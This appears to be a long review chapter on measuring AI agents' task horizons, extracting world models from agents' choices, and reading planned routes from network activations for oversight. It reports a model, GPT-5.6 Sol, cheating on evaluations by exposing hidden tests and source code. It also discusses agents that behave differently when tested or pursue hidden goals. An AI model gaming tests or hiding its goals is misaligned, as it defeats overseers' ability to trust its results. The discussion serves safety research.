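However, the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks belong to which group can delegate more safely than one who knows only the average success rate, and can avoid rerunning the agent on tasks it always fails.

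### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task set with one that has more long tasks. The announcement, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), gives new values for 14 models. The table takes five models from it and adds two later ones.

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
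| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

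The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which also quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The first five values predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50 percent line at a longer task length, so removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.5 fell to about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The penalty had also lowered 80 percent horizons, so the 27 minutes in the worked example is probably slightly too low.

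Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing depend on where the trend line starts. METR gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

Fithian's flat stretch makes the recent acceleration harder to interpret. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard, a slightly better model can jump from one to the other, which counts as almost four doublings. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a horizon of about six minutes, so the 89-day figure includes some progress through this easier range.

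It does not seem to explain all the growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 both lie above the flat stretch, and the rise from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months means a doubling about every 113 days. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but this rate is much closer to the recent estimates than to the long-run one.

### Running out of hard tasks

The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is easy to estimate when the agent passes most of the shorter tasks and fails most of the longer ones. METR's set contains no task over 30 hours and only 31 of eight hours or more, of which people have completed five under timed conditions. The newest models fail so few of these tasks that it is hard to tell where their success rate falls. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

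A handful of tasks can now change the result substantially. Excluding the tasks whose solutions are public reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from just under twelve hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all its gains over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of optimisation. Errors in the human completion times add to the uncertainty, because the tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length was overestimated.

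GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a different problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same basic set-up. In some intermediate submissions it packaged code that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
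|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | far beyond the reliable range |

The first row follows METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure, which may understate the model's ability because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three values as robust. For oversight, the difference between the rows is more informative than any single value, because a supervisor who looked only at test results would have counted the cheating as success and arrived at the value in the bottom row.

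In METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

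Training may be part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but it may take months to tell whether a new research direction is good.

### How small errors add up

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability q, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing is qⁿ. At a success rate of 99 percent per step, half of all runs fail by step 69, and at 99.9 percent, half fail by step 693.

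| Success per step | Steps at 50 percent overall | Steps at 80 percent overall | Steps at 99 percent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9 percent | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99 percent | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model finish tasks about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

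METR's data don't fit a constant chance of error per minute of work, which would make the 50 percent horizon about three times the 80 percent horizon. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, it was nearly eleven times as long. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for an AI, as the GPT-5 results suggest, so the agent fails some short tasks and passes some very long ones. The seven-second figure also depends heavily on the choice of formula, since a constant error rate with the same 289-minute midpoint would put the 99 percent horizon at about four minutes.

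Real agents also break the formula's other assumptions. They can recover from a mistake, for example when a failed test reveals a bug, so long runs succeed more often than qⁿ predicts. One mistake can also lead to more mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues tested for the second effect by giving language models both the plan and the knowledge needed for a long task. The task was like asking a person to keep a running total of a long list of purchases with the price list on the desk. Since the models only had to carry out the plan, any failure was a mistake in execution.

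Sinha and colleagues found that the models were more likely to err when their input contained their own earlier errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. The length of the input alone did not explain the effect, and larger models were no less prone to it.

For example, a hypothetical agent with 99 percent accuracy per step has an 18 percent chance of making at least one mistake in its next 20 steps. If an earlier error lowers its accuracy to 95 percent, that chance rises to 64 percent. In a task that one mistake ruins, the extra errors do not change the score because the run has already failed. They do most harm in work that the agent could otherwise have repaired, and in work where each wrong action does further damage.

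Letting the models reason before they answered reduced self-conditioning and enabled them to carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. Since such reasoning is now common in the strongest agents, self-conditioning may be weaker in them than in the models of 2025. It is still a reason to doubt that the errors in a long task are independent.

### Evidence from real work

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. A program can score them, they need no cooperation with other people or agents, and in few of them does a mistake have severe consequences. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that because of these features and a small, biased sample of human testers, the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the results for 2025 rested on only 14 tasks of one to four hours, on public topics, so a developer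 could train for them even by accident.

Witkin goes too far, because the tasks do distinguish weak models from strong ones, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other areas, including self-driving and computer use. But the horizons differed greatly between areas, which supports the narrower point that a twelve-hour horizon on METR's software tasks does not imply a twelve-hour horizon in other work. METR also found that success drops substantially when people judge all of an agent's work instead of relying on an automatic score.

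Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a stronger case with figures from inside the AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published its models' monthly success rates from January to July on real research tasks of different lengths. Naam calls it the first data this detailed from inside an AI company. Google DeepMind then published a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI extended its own in November.

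In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the newer data to estimate an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Based on the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, METR's trend would predict horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

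Part of this gap comes from differences in the people used for comparison. METR times people who are new to a project, while the company data concern researchers' own work, and Naam accepts that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than a newcomer. If specialists are ten times faster, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, or about two doublings. The slow growth is harder to explain. One possible explanation is that researchers gave the agents more difficult work as the agents improved, which would hold the success rate down.

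Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index.

METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, the goal of a public contest in which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. It compared the cost of the models' progress with that of human progress, which it put at about $2,500 for each further 1 percent but considers very uncertain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each run could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. Agents stopped being better value than people at budgets between $0 and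 $3,300, depending on the model. Newer models may do better.

The evidence supports METR's ranking of models and the direction of its trend much better than it supports the estimates, in hours, of how long a task the models can finish. Success rates on a company's own tasks are a better guide to how much work it can hand over to agents.

### The interval between human checks

People are tempted to check an agent less often when it can finish longer tasks. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one step out of a thousand, and its supervisor accepts a 10 percent chance of a mistake between checks. She can let it run for about 105 steps before checking. If a new version makes one mistake in ten thousand steps, she can let it run for 1,053 steps at the same risk.

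The second agent is ten times more reliable, but its supervisor checks it a tenth as often, so a mistake between checks is just as likely. She also has ten times as much to read at each check, and an error near the start can affect a thousand later actions before she sees it. If she had kept checking every 105 steps, the chance of a mistake between checks would have fallen to about 1 percent. Competition will often push companies towards the longer interval, since human attention is expensive.

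Agents' speed makes their work harder to supervise. An agent that works four times as fast as a person finishes an eight-hour task in two hours. A supervisor with ten such agents receives a finished task every 12 minutes, and has only that long to judge what would take a person a full day. She will probably rely on automatic tests, which GPT-5.6 Sol learned to get round, so she also needs some record of how the agent reached its result. A later section covers systems that monitor whole runs for unwanted actions.

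Time horizons don't show how long an agent can safely work between human checks, because they count every failure equally. An agent that gives up and one that deletes a customer database both score zero. Checking at fixed intervals is a poor safeguard against destructive failures, which may take only one step. It makes more sense to require approval before any irreversible action, however recently someone checked, and to allow longer intervals when the agent is working on a disposable copy.

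The self-conditioning experiments suggest that an agent may make more errors when its earlier mistakes stay in its context. When a check finds a mistake, restarting from the last sound version, with the faulty steps removed, may therefore work better than telling the agent about the mistake and letting it carry on. This is possible only if someone saved such a version, and the longer the interval between checks, the more good work is lost in the restart.

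## The proof that capable long-horizon agents contain world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible at a wide enough range of goals with many sub-goals, anyone who can watch it choose between goals can work out how its environment responds to actions. Such an agent therefore contains a world model, even if it has no separate component for one. The language-model agents that METR tests have no such component, yet they finish jobs that take people hours. The result contrasts with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no world model because an agent can consult the world itself.

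They also suggest that people could oversee an agent whose workings they don't understand by extracting its world model and using it to check the agent's plans. How far that is possible depends on the details of the proof.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the true state and can get from any state to any other. There is no reward, because the agent works towards whatever goal someone gives it.

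A sub-goal is a state to reach, an action to take, or both, to be achieved now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The *goal depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. "Eventually reach the loading bay" has a depth of one, however far away the bay is, so METR's horizons, which are measured in hours, cannot be converted into goal depths.

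The failure rate d sets how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60 percent of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54 percent of the time. The theorem requires the agent to meet this standard for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of those goals. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's design or training, except that the agent always takes the same action given the same goal and history.

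### How a choice between goals reveals a probability

Suppose a warehouse robot has to push a sticky door, which opens on 30 percent of pushes. An observer doesn't know this figure and wants to learn it from the robot's choices. She offers the robot two ways to succeed:

- Raise the left arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Raise the right arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

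The robot can always return to the door for another push, and it cannot change how often the door opens. Its best chance of success therefore depends only on which arm it raises.

| k | Chance of success, left arm | Chance of success, right arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 percent | 97.2 percent |
| 1 | 14.9 percent | 85.1 percent |
| 2 | 38.3 percent | 61.7 percent |
| 3 | 65.0 percent | 35.0 percent |
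| 4 | 85.0 percent | 15.0 percent |

A perfect robot raises its right arm when k is 0, 1 or 2 and its left arm when k is 3 or more. The observer divides the switching point by the number of pushes and gets 3/10. If the door opened on 60 percent of pushes, the switch would come at k = 6. She only needs to see which arm goes up, so the robot never has to push the door. She repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state to get all the transition probabilities, which together make up a world model.

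An imperfect robot may switch at a different value of k. With a failure rate of 0.1, this robot still has to switch at k = 3, because raising the wrong arm at any value of k would reduce its chance of success by more than that rate allows. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can raise the wrong arm when k is 2 or 3. The switch may then come at 2, 3 or 4, so the observer's estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

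Over N pushes, the door opens NP times on average, with a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)). Richens and colleagues show that the switching point lies within 1/√(1 − d) standard deviations of that average. Dividing by N turns this into a limit on the error of the estimate, P̂. A goal with N pushes has a depth of 2N + 1, because it begins with the arm and then has two sub-goals for each push (being at the door and pushing, then getting the right outcome). Replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem:

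|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

The table shows the largest possible error for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1.

| True probability P | n = 51 | n = 201 | n = 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

At a depth of 51, the estimate is reasonably good for an event with a 50% chance of happening, but for an event with a 1% chance, the error can be as large as twice the probability. Even at a depth of 2,001, an event with a 0.1% chance may be missing from the model.

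This is a serious gap, because many dangerous events are rare. Suppose a forklift's brakes fail on 1 percent of stops. Over 25 stops, which correspond to a depth of 51, the brakes have a 78 percent chance of never failing. A perfect agent therefore prefers "no failures" to "at least one failure". It would make the same choice at any failure rate up to about 2.7 percent, so we can't tell from its choices on these goals whether the brakes are perfect or fail once in 40 stops. The agent may know the failure rate more precisely, but the theorem doesn't require it to.

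### Deeper goals and higher failure rates

The bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, for any failure rate d below 1. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can achieve long-horizon goals must have learned a highly accurate model, even if it usually fails. For example, when P is 0.5, the bound is 0.1 for an agent that manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate at a depth of 501. That is slightly lower than the bound for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at a depth of 51.

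But real agents usually do worse as goals get deeper. Suppose an agent loses 1 percent of its remaining chance of success at each sub-goal, and so achieves 0.99ⁿ of the best possible rate at depth n. For P = 0.5, the error bound then falls to about 0.12 at a depth of 100 but rises to 0.39 by a depth of 501. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a precise model for this agent at any depth.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this problem. Their result applies to any imperfect agent whose choices are fully determined by the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails more often than that. They conclude that expecting one guarantee to cover a whole environment is unrealistic, and that people should ask which transitions an agent has mastered. For example, completing a purchase on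 a website may depend on a single step, such as logging in, while the agent can be badly wrong about pages it never uses.

### Why immediate goals are different

Richens and colleagues' second theorem covers agents whose goals must all be met in the next state. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices don't narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability.

Suppose a robot can press either of two buttons to light a lamp, and it presses the left one. An observer can conclude that the left button is at least as good as the right. But if the two are equally good, pressing the left is a perfect choice whether both work 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. The observer can never rule out a tie from choices about immediate outcomes, so those choices don't reveal how often the buttons work. With longer goals, she can find out by making the robot choose between aiming for several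 successes and aiming for several failures with the same button.

The theorem shows only that agents with immediate goals don't need a world model. They may still have learned one for other reasons. These agents are also a much narrower group than agents with a short training horizon. DreamerV3, for example, was trained with a short horizon but still learned to reach distant goals.

### The experiment with 20 states

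To test the extraction procedure, Richens and colleagues generated an environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The table shows the average error of those estimates.

| Steps of exploration | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
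|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low. As the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the bound would suggest.

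For a given agent, however, asking about goals deeper than 100 hardly helped. Each agent planned its actions with an explicit model it had built from its exploration, so deeper questions recovered that model more precisely, including its mistakes.

The experiment is also limited because every agent in it already had a world model. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, and the results show that it works on small planners. The experiment didn't test whether a model-free agent, such as a neural network trained only to act, contains a model that people can extract.

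### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose randomly among actions and rarely see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, with some trade-offs.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below 0.5. Otherwise, the robot at the door could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise and still succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot, and nothing could be learned from its choices. The error bound is also looser than for agents that don't choose at random. With d = 0.1 and a depth of 51, it rises from 0.105 to 0.19 when P = 0.5, and from 0.021 to 0.087 when P = 0.01, which is nearly nine times P.

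The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It covers even an environment in which every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. With no time limit, a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door the required number of times, so its only intelligent decision is which arm to raise first. It can achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result may fail if slow success counts for less. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, since an agent that sees nothing useful can then be perfect without knowing anything about its environment.

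Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. The original questions combine a huge number of possible sequences. Ten pushes of a door, for example, can turn out in 1,024 ways. His questions have only two branches, such as "the door opens on one push" and "the door stays shut for s pushes in a row". A perfect robot facing the 30 percent door chooses "stays shut" when s is 1, 2 or 3, and "opens" when s is 4. These four answers show that P is between 0.276 and 0.318.

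*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes a different approach to hidden states, using bets about what the agent will observe. Suppose a robot has to bet on whether a forklift will come out of an aisle. It should bet "yes" whether the chance is 60 percent or 90 percent, so even perfect bets don't reveal the probability. An observer can find it by asking the robot to choose between betting on the forklift and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the robot prefers the forklift bet when the lottery's chance is 85 percent and the lottery when it is 95 percent, it is treating the forklift's chance as about 90 percent.

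Nayebi's results require only good performance on average, which is more realistic than a guarantee for every goal. They also show when an agent must remember something it can no longer see. If two histories call for opposite bets but leave the agent's memory in the same state, the agent will do badly after at least one of them. To do well on average, a robot tested often enough on crates that have disappeared behind shelves must therefore keep track of them. But no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep track of things that, in Nayebi's words, are "never tested by the goals", so the hidden-obstacle problem remains for any hazard missing from the tests.

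### What language models seem to know

The classic evidence that language models form an internal picture of a world comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on the moves of Othello games, without showing it the board. The researchers could still read the positions of the discs from the model's internal activity, and when they changed this internal record, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

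Richens and colleagues don't count this as a world model, because it represents the current state and doesn't predict what an action will lead to. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because keeping the board up to date requires the network to work out which discs each move turns over.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models' knowledge is coherent. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist. Forced detours caused many routes to fail. Models trained on random routes handled detours much better than models trained on the shortest routes.

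These results don't contradict the theorem. A model that fails after a detour also fails at many goals with several sub-goals, so it is not the kind of agent the theorem covers. The better results from random routes also fit the theorem, since random routes combine streets in more ways and give the model less chance to succeed with a bad map. But the results show that people can infer little about a model's knowledge from its success on ordinary tasks.

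An incoherent world model can still be accurate about the transitions a task depends on. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated maze of 625 cells, in which an agent planned its routes using a model learned from limited experience. They checked which transitions the agent's behaviour implied it could predict accurately. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they placed these at transitions that passed the check, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that failed.

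Today's language models are far more capable than the taxi models, but the tests in *Qwen-AgentWorld* showed that they still make many mistakes when predicting how a computer will respond. Those tests don't bear directly on the theorem, because they measure written predictions and the theorem is about choices between goals. A model might be good at either one and bad at the other.

Language models seem to represent some parts of their environments accurately and others inaccurately, so a yes or no answer to whether they contain a world model would be too simple. The theorem implies that they must represent more of their environments accurately to succeed at a wider range of long-horizon goals.

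The theorem leaves open whether developers should build a separate world model. Richens and colleagues think it removes a key reason for avoiding one, since an agent has to learn how its environment works anyway. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also cites the theorem as showing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. But the theorem applies equally to an agent with no separate model, so it is compatible with Zhu's argument that a language model can learn a world model through ordinary training.

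### Whether overseers could extract the model

Richens and colleagues see the theorem as "a theoretical guarantee that we can extract an accurate world model" from any sufficiently capable agent. The extraction procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it would work even if a company kept the network's weights secret. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when people would need it most. Several proposals for checking an AI system's actions, covered in a later section, depend on such a model.

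The number of questions is the most obvious obstacle. The experiment's environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. At a depth of 51, an observer can find each switching point with about five questions by halving the range each time, or about 10,000 questions in total. A workplace described by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a door is open, has about a million states. If a robot there has ten possible actions, there are about 11 trillion transition probabilities. At five questions each and a thousand questions a second, extracting them all would take about 1,700 years. Overseers could ask only about the transitions they consider important, but they would first have to identify them.

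They would also have to confirm that the agent is competent enough for the theorem to apply. The failure rate is measured against the best possible agent, and calculating that agent's success rate requires knowing how the environment works. Lu and colleagues' method for certifying individual transitions similarly requires the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it, in advance. They suggest getting this from a simulator, recorded data or direct measurements.

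Extracting a world model from an agent without first checking that the agent is competent is risky. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. An overseer who assumed the agent was competent could extract that false model and use it to approve the agent's next plan.

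The agent's answers must also match how it would really act. The proof guarantees this by defining an agent as a rule that turns goals and histories into actions. But a language model might recognise a string of strange questions about arms and doors as a test and answer differently from how it would act at work. The procedure also assumes that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three: a model and a goal determine a policy, a policy and a model reveal the goal, and a policy and a goal reveal the model. If the agent is secretly pursuing a different goal, which is when oversight is most needed, an overseer who relies on the stated goal will extract the wrong model.

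Every question also has to name a starting state, an action and a result. This is easy for a door, but much harder for "the customer now trusts the agent too much". An overseer can't ask about a hazard that nobody has thought to define. After an accident, she may also want to know what would have happened on that occasion if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi shows that the transition probabilities don't generally determine this.

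The method looks more useful for finding an agent's mistakes in a small, well-understood setting. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's choices fit its own beliefs closely enough, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. An engineer could use it to estimate how often the warehouse robot expects its door to open, then compare the estimate with the door's sensor records. If the robot's choices imply that the door opens on 90 percent of pushes and the records show 30 percent, she has found a false belief before it causes an accident. This takes a few queries about one transition.

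Even a perfect extraction wouldn't reveal how the agent makes its decisions. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), the conference version of the paper, proves only that the information is present in such agents' choices, though its title could suggest that they must consult a model when they act. A huge book listing the right first action for every goal would also "contain" a world model in this sense, since a reader could work out the probabilities from its entries, although the book itself predicts nothing. An agent might likewise have learned good responses without comparing possible futures. To find out whether it looks ahead, researchers have to examine the network's internal computations.

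## Reading an agent's plan before it acts

If an agent forms a plan before it acts, people who can read the plan may be able to stop the agent in time. Researchers have made the most progress with a small network that plays a puzzle game. They can read its intended route from its internal activity many moves in advance, and they can change that route. With large language models, people rely mainly on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its actions.

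### The box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box stands on a target square. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good. The levels in these experiments have four boxes in an eight-by-eight area, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network called a *deep repeated ConvLSTM*, or DRC, which learns such games by ordinary reinforcement learning. It receives rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step. Although the DRC has no world model component, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites results in which it beat MuZero at Sokoban.

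The DRC is recurrent, and the memory it carries from move to move is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Before every move, the network runs through these layers three times, and each pass starts from the results of the last. Extra passes let it work on a problem for longer with the same weights.

Researchers can give the network extra passes by showing it the same board several times and ignoring the moves it proposes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report that six of these "thinking steps" at the start of a level raise the success rate by 4.7 percent, with larger gains on levels that need long solutions. Without them, the network tends to place its first box about four steps too early in levels where that box can block the others. The network also learned to gain time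 by itself, sometimes walking in a circle before making a push it can't undo. Its internal plan changes 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times.

### Finding the route with a probe

For every square, Bush and colleagues looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible values for each are up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it play 3,000 levels and filled them in afterwards.

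They then trained probes to give the same answers from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. For each square, a probe scores each possible answer with a learned weighted sum of the 32 numbers in one layer, then picks the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights, a probe can hardly solve the puzzle itself. Probes given the board instead of the activations did far worse, which suggests that the network had already computed the route.

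When the researchers draw the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets over successive passes, several at a time. If a shorter route turns out to be blocked, the arrows shift to a longer one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested such probes on hard levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, and their probe for the agent's own steps scored 72.3. F1 falls both when a probe misses real moves and when it reports false ones. The box probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy.

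These figures are for single squares, but an overseer needs to know the whole route. If a route has ten pushes and the probe reads each one correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right only 35 percent of the time. Such a probe is accurate enough to detect a box heading for the wrong side of the board, but not to confirm that every push is safe.

### Changing the route

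To find out whether the network uses what a probe detects, researchers change the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

In a made-up example, a square has two activations, (1, 3). The probe's weights are (2, 0) for "push right" and (0, 1) for "never", so the scores are 2 and 3 and the probe predicts "never". Adding the "push right" weights to the activations gives (3, 3), which changes the scores to 6 and 3, so the probe predicts "push right". If the network uses the same information, the agent should now push the box right.

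Bush and colleagues tried this on levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to squares along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random weights of similar size.

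| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The levels were simple and handmade. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box as intended in 49.3 percent of attempts. Many of the failures were attempts to make the network push a box where it would get stuck, which the network seems to resist. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers counted an attempt as a success if they could turn the box in any of the three other directions without getting it stuck.

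Changing the agent's own direction worked only 7.1 percent of the time, although the probe for it was fairly accurate. An overseer who judged the probe by its accuracy alone would have overestimated its influence on the agent's next move. Edits also tend not to last. Once the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually found a better route and followed it.

### How the network builds its plan

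*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that people can read the plan without a probe. The network's memory has 96 grids, called channels, and 59 of them represent paths. A high value on one square of a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

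The agent builds its plan with small filters that pass activity from each square to its neighbours. A filter in a "right" channel extends a path from a box one square to the right, while another works backwards from a target. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase its last steps so that another route can form. If two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

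These filters encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. The network learned this without anyone building it in, and uses it to choose its moves.

Researchers disagree about whether the process counts as search. Bush and colleagues think the network evaluates routes, because it abandons bad ones. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that it scores several complete plans and picks the best. They found none, though they have low confidence in this conclusion. If they are right, an overseer can read the network's current planned route but won't find a list of rejected alternatives with reasons.

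### Chess moves, rhymes and unspoken words

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues also found evidence of look-ahead in a much stronger game-playing network, the one in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which they studied without its usual search. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. Changing activations on the squares involved in future moves also had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose in the present. Bush and colleagues note that this work did not investigate a wider ability to plan.

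In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a short plan inside a language model. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet, its activations already represented possible last words for that line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

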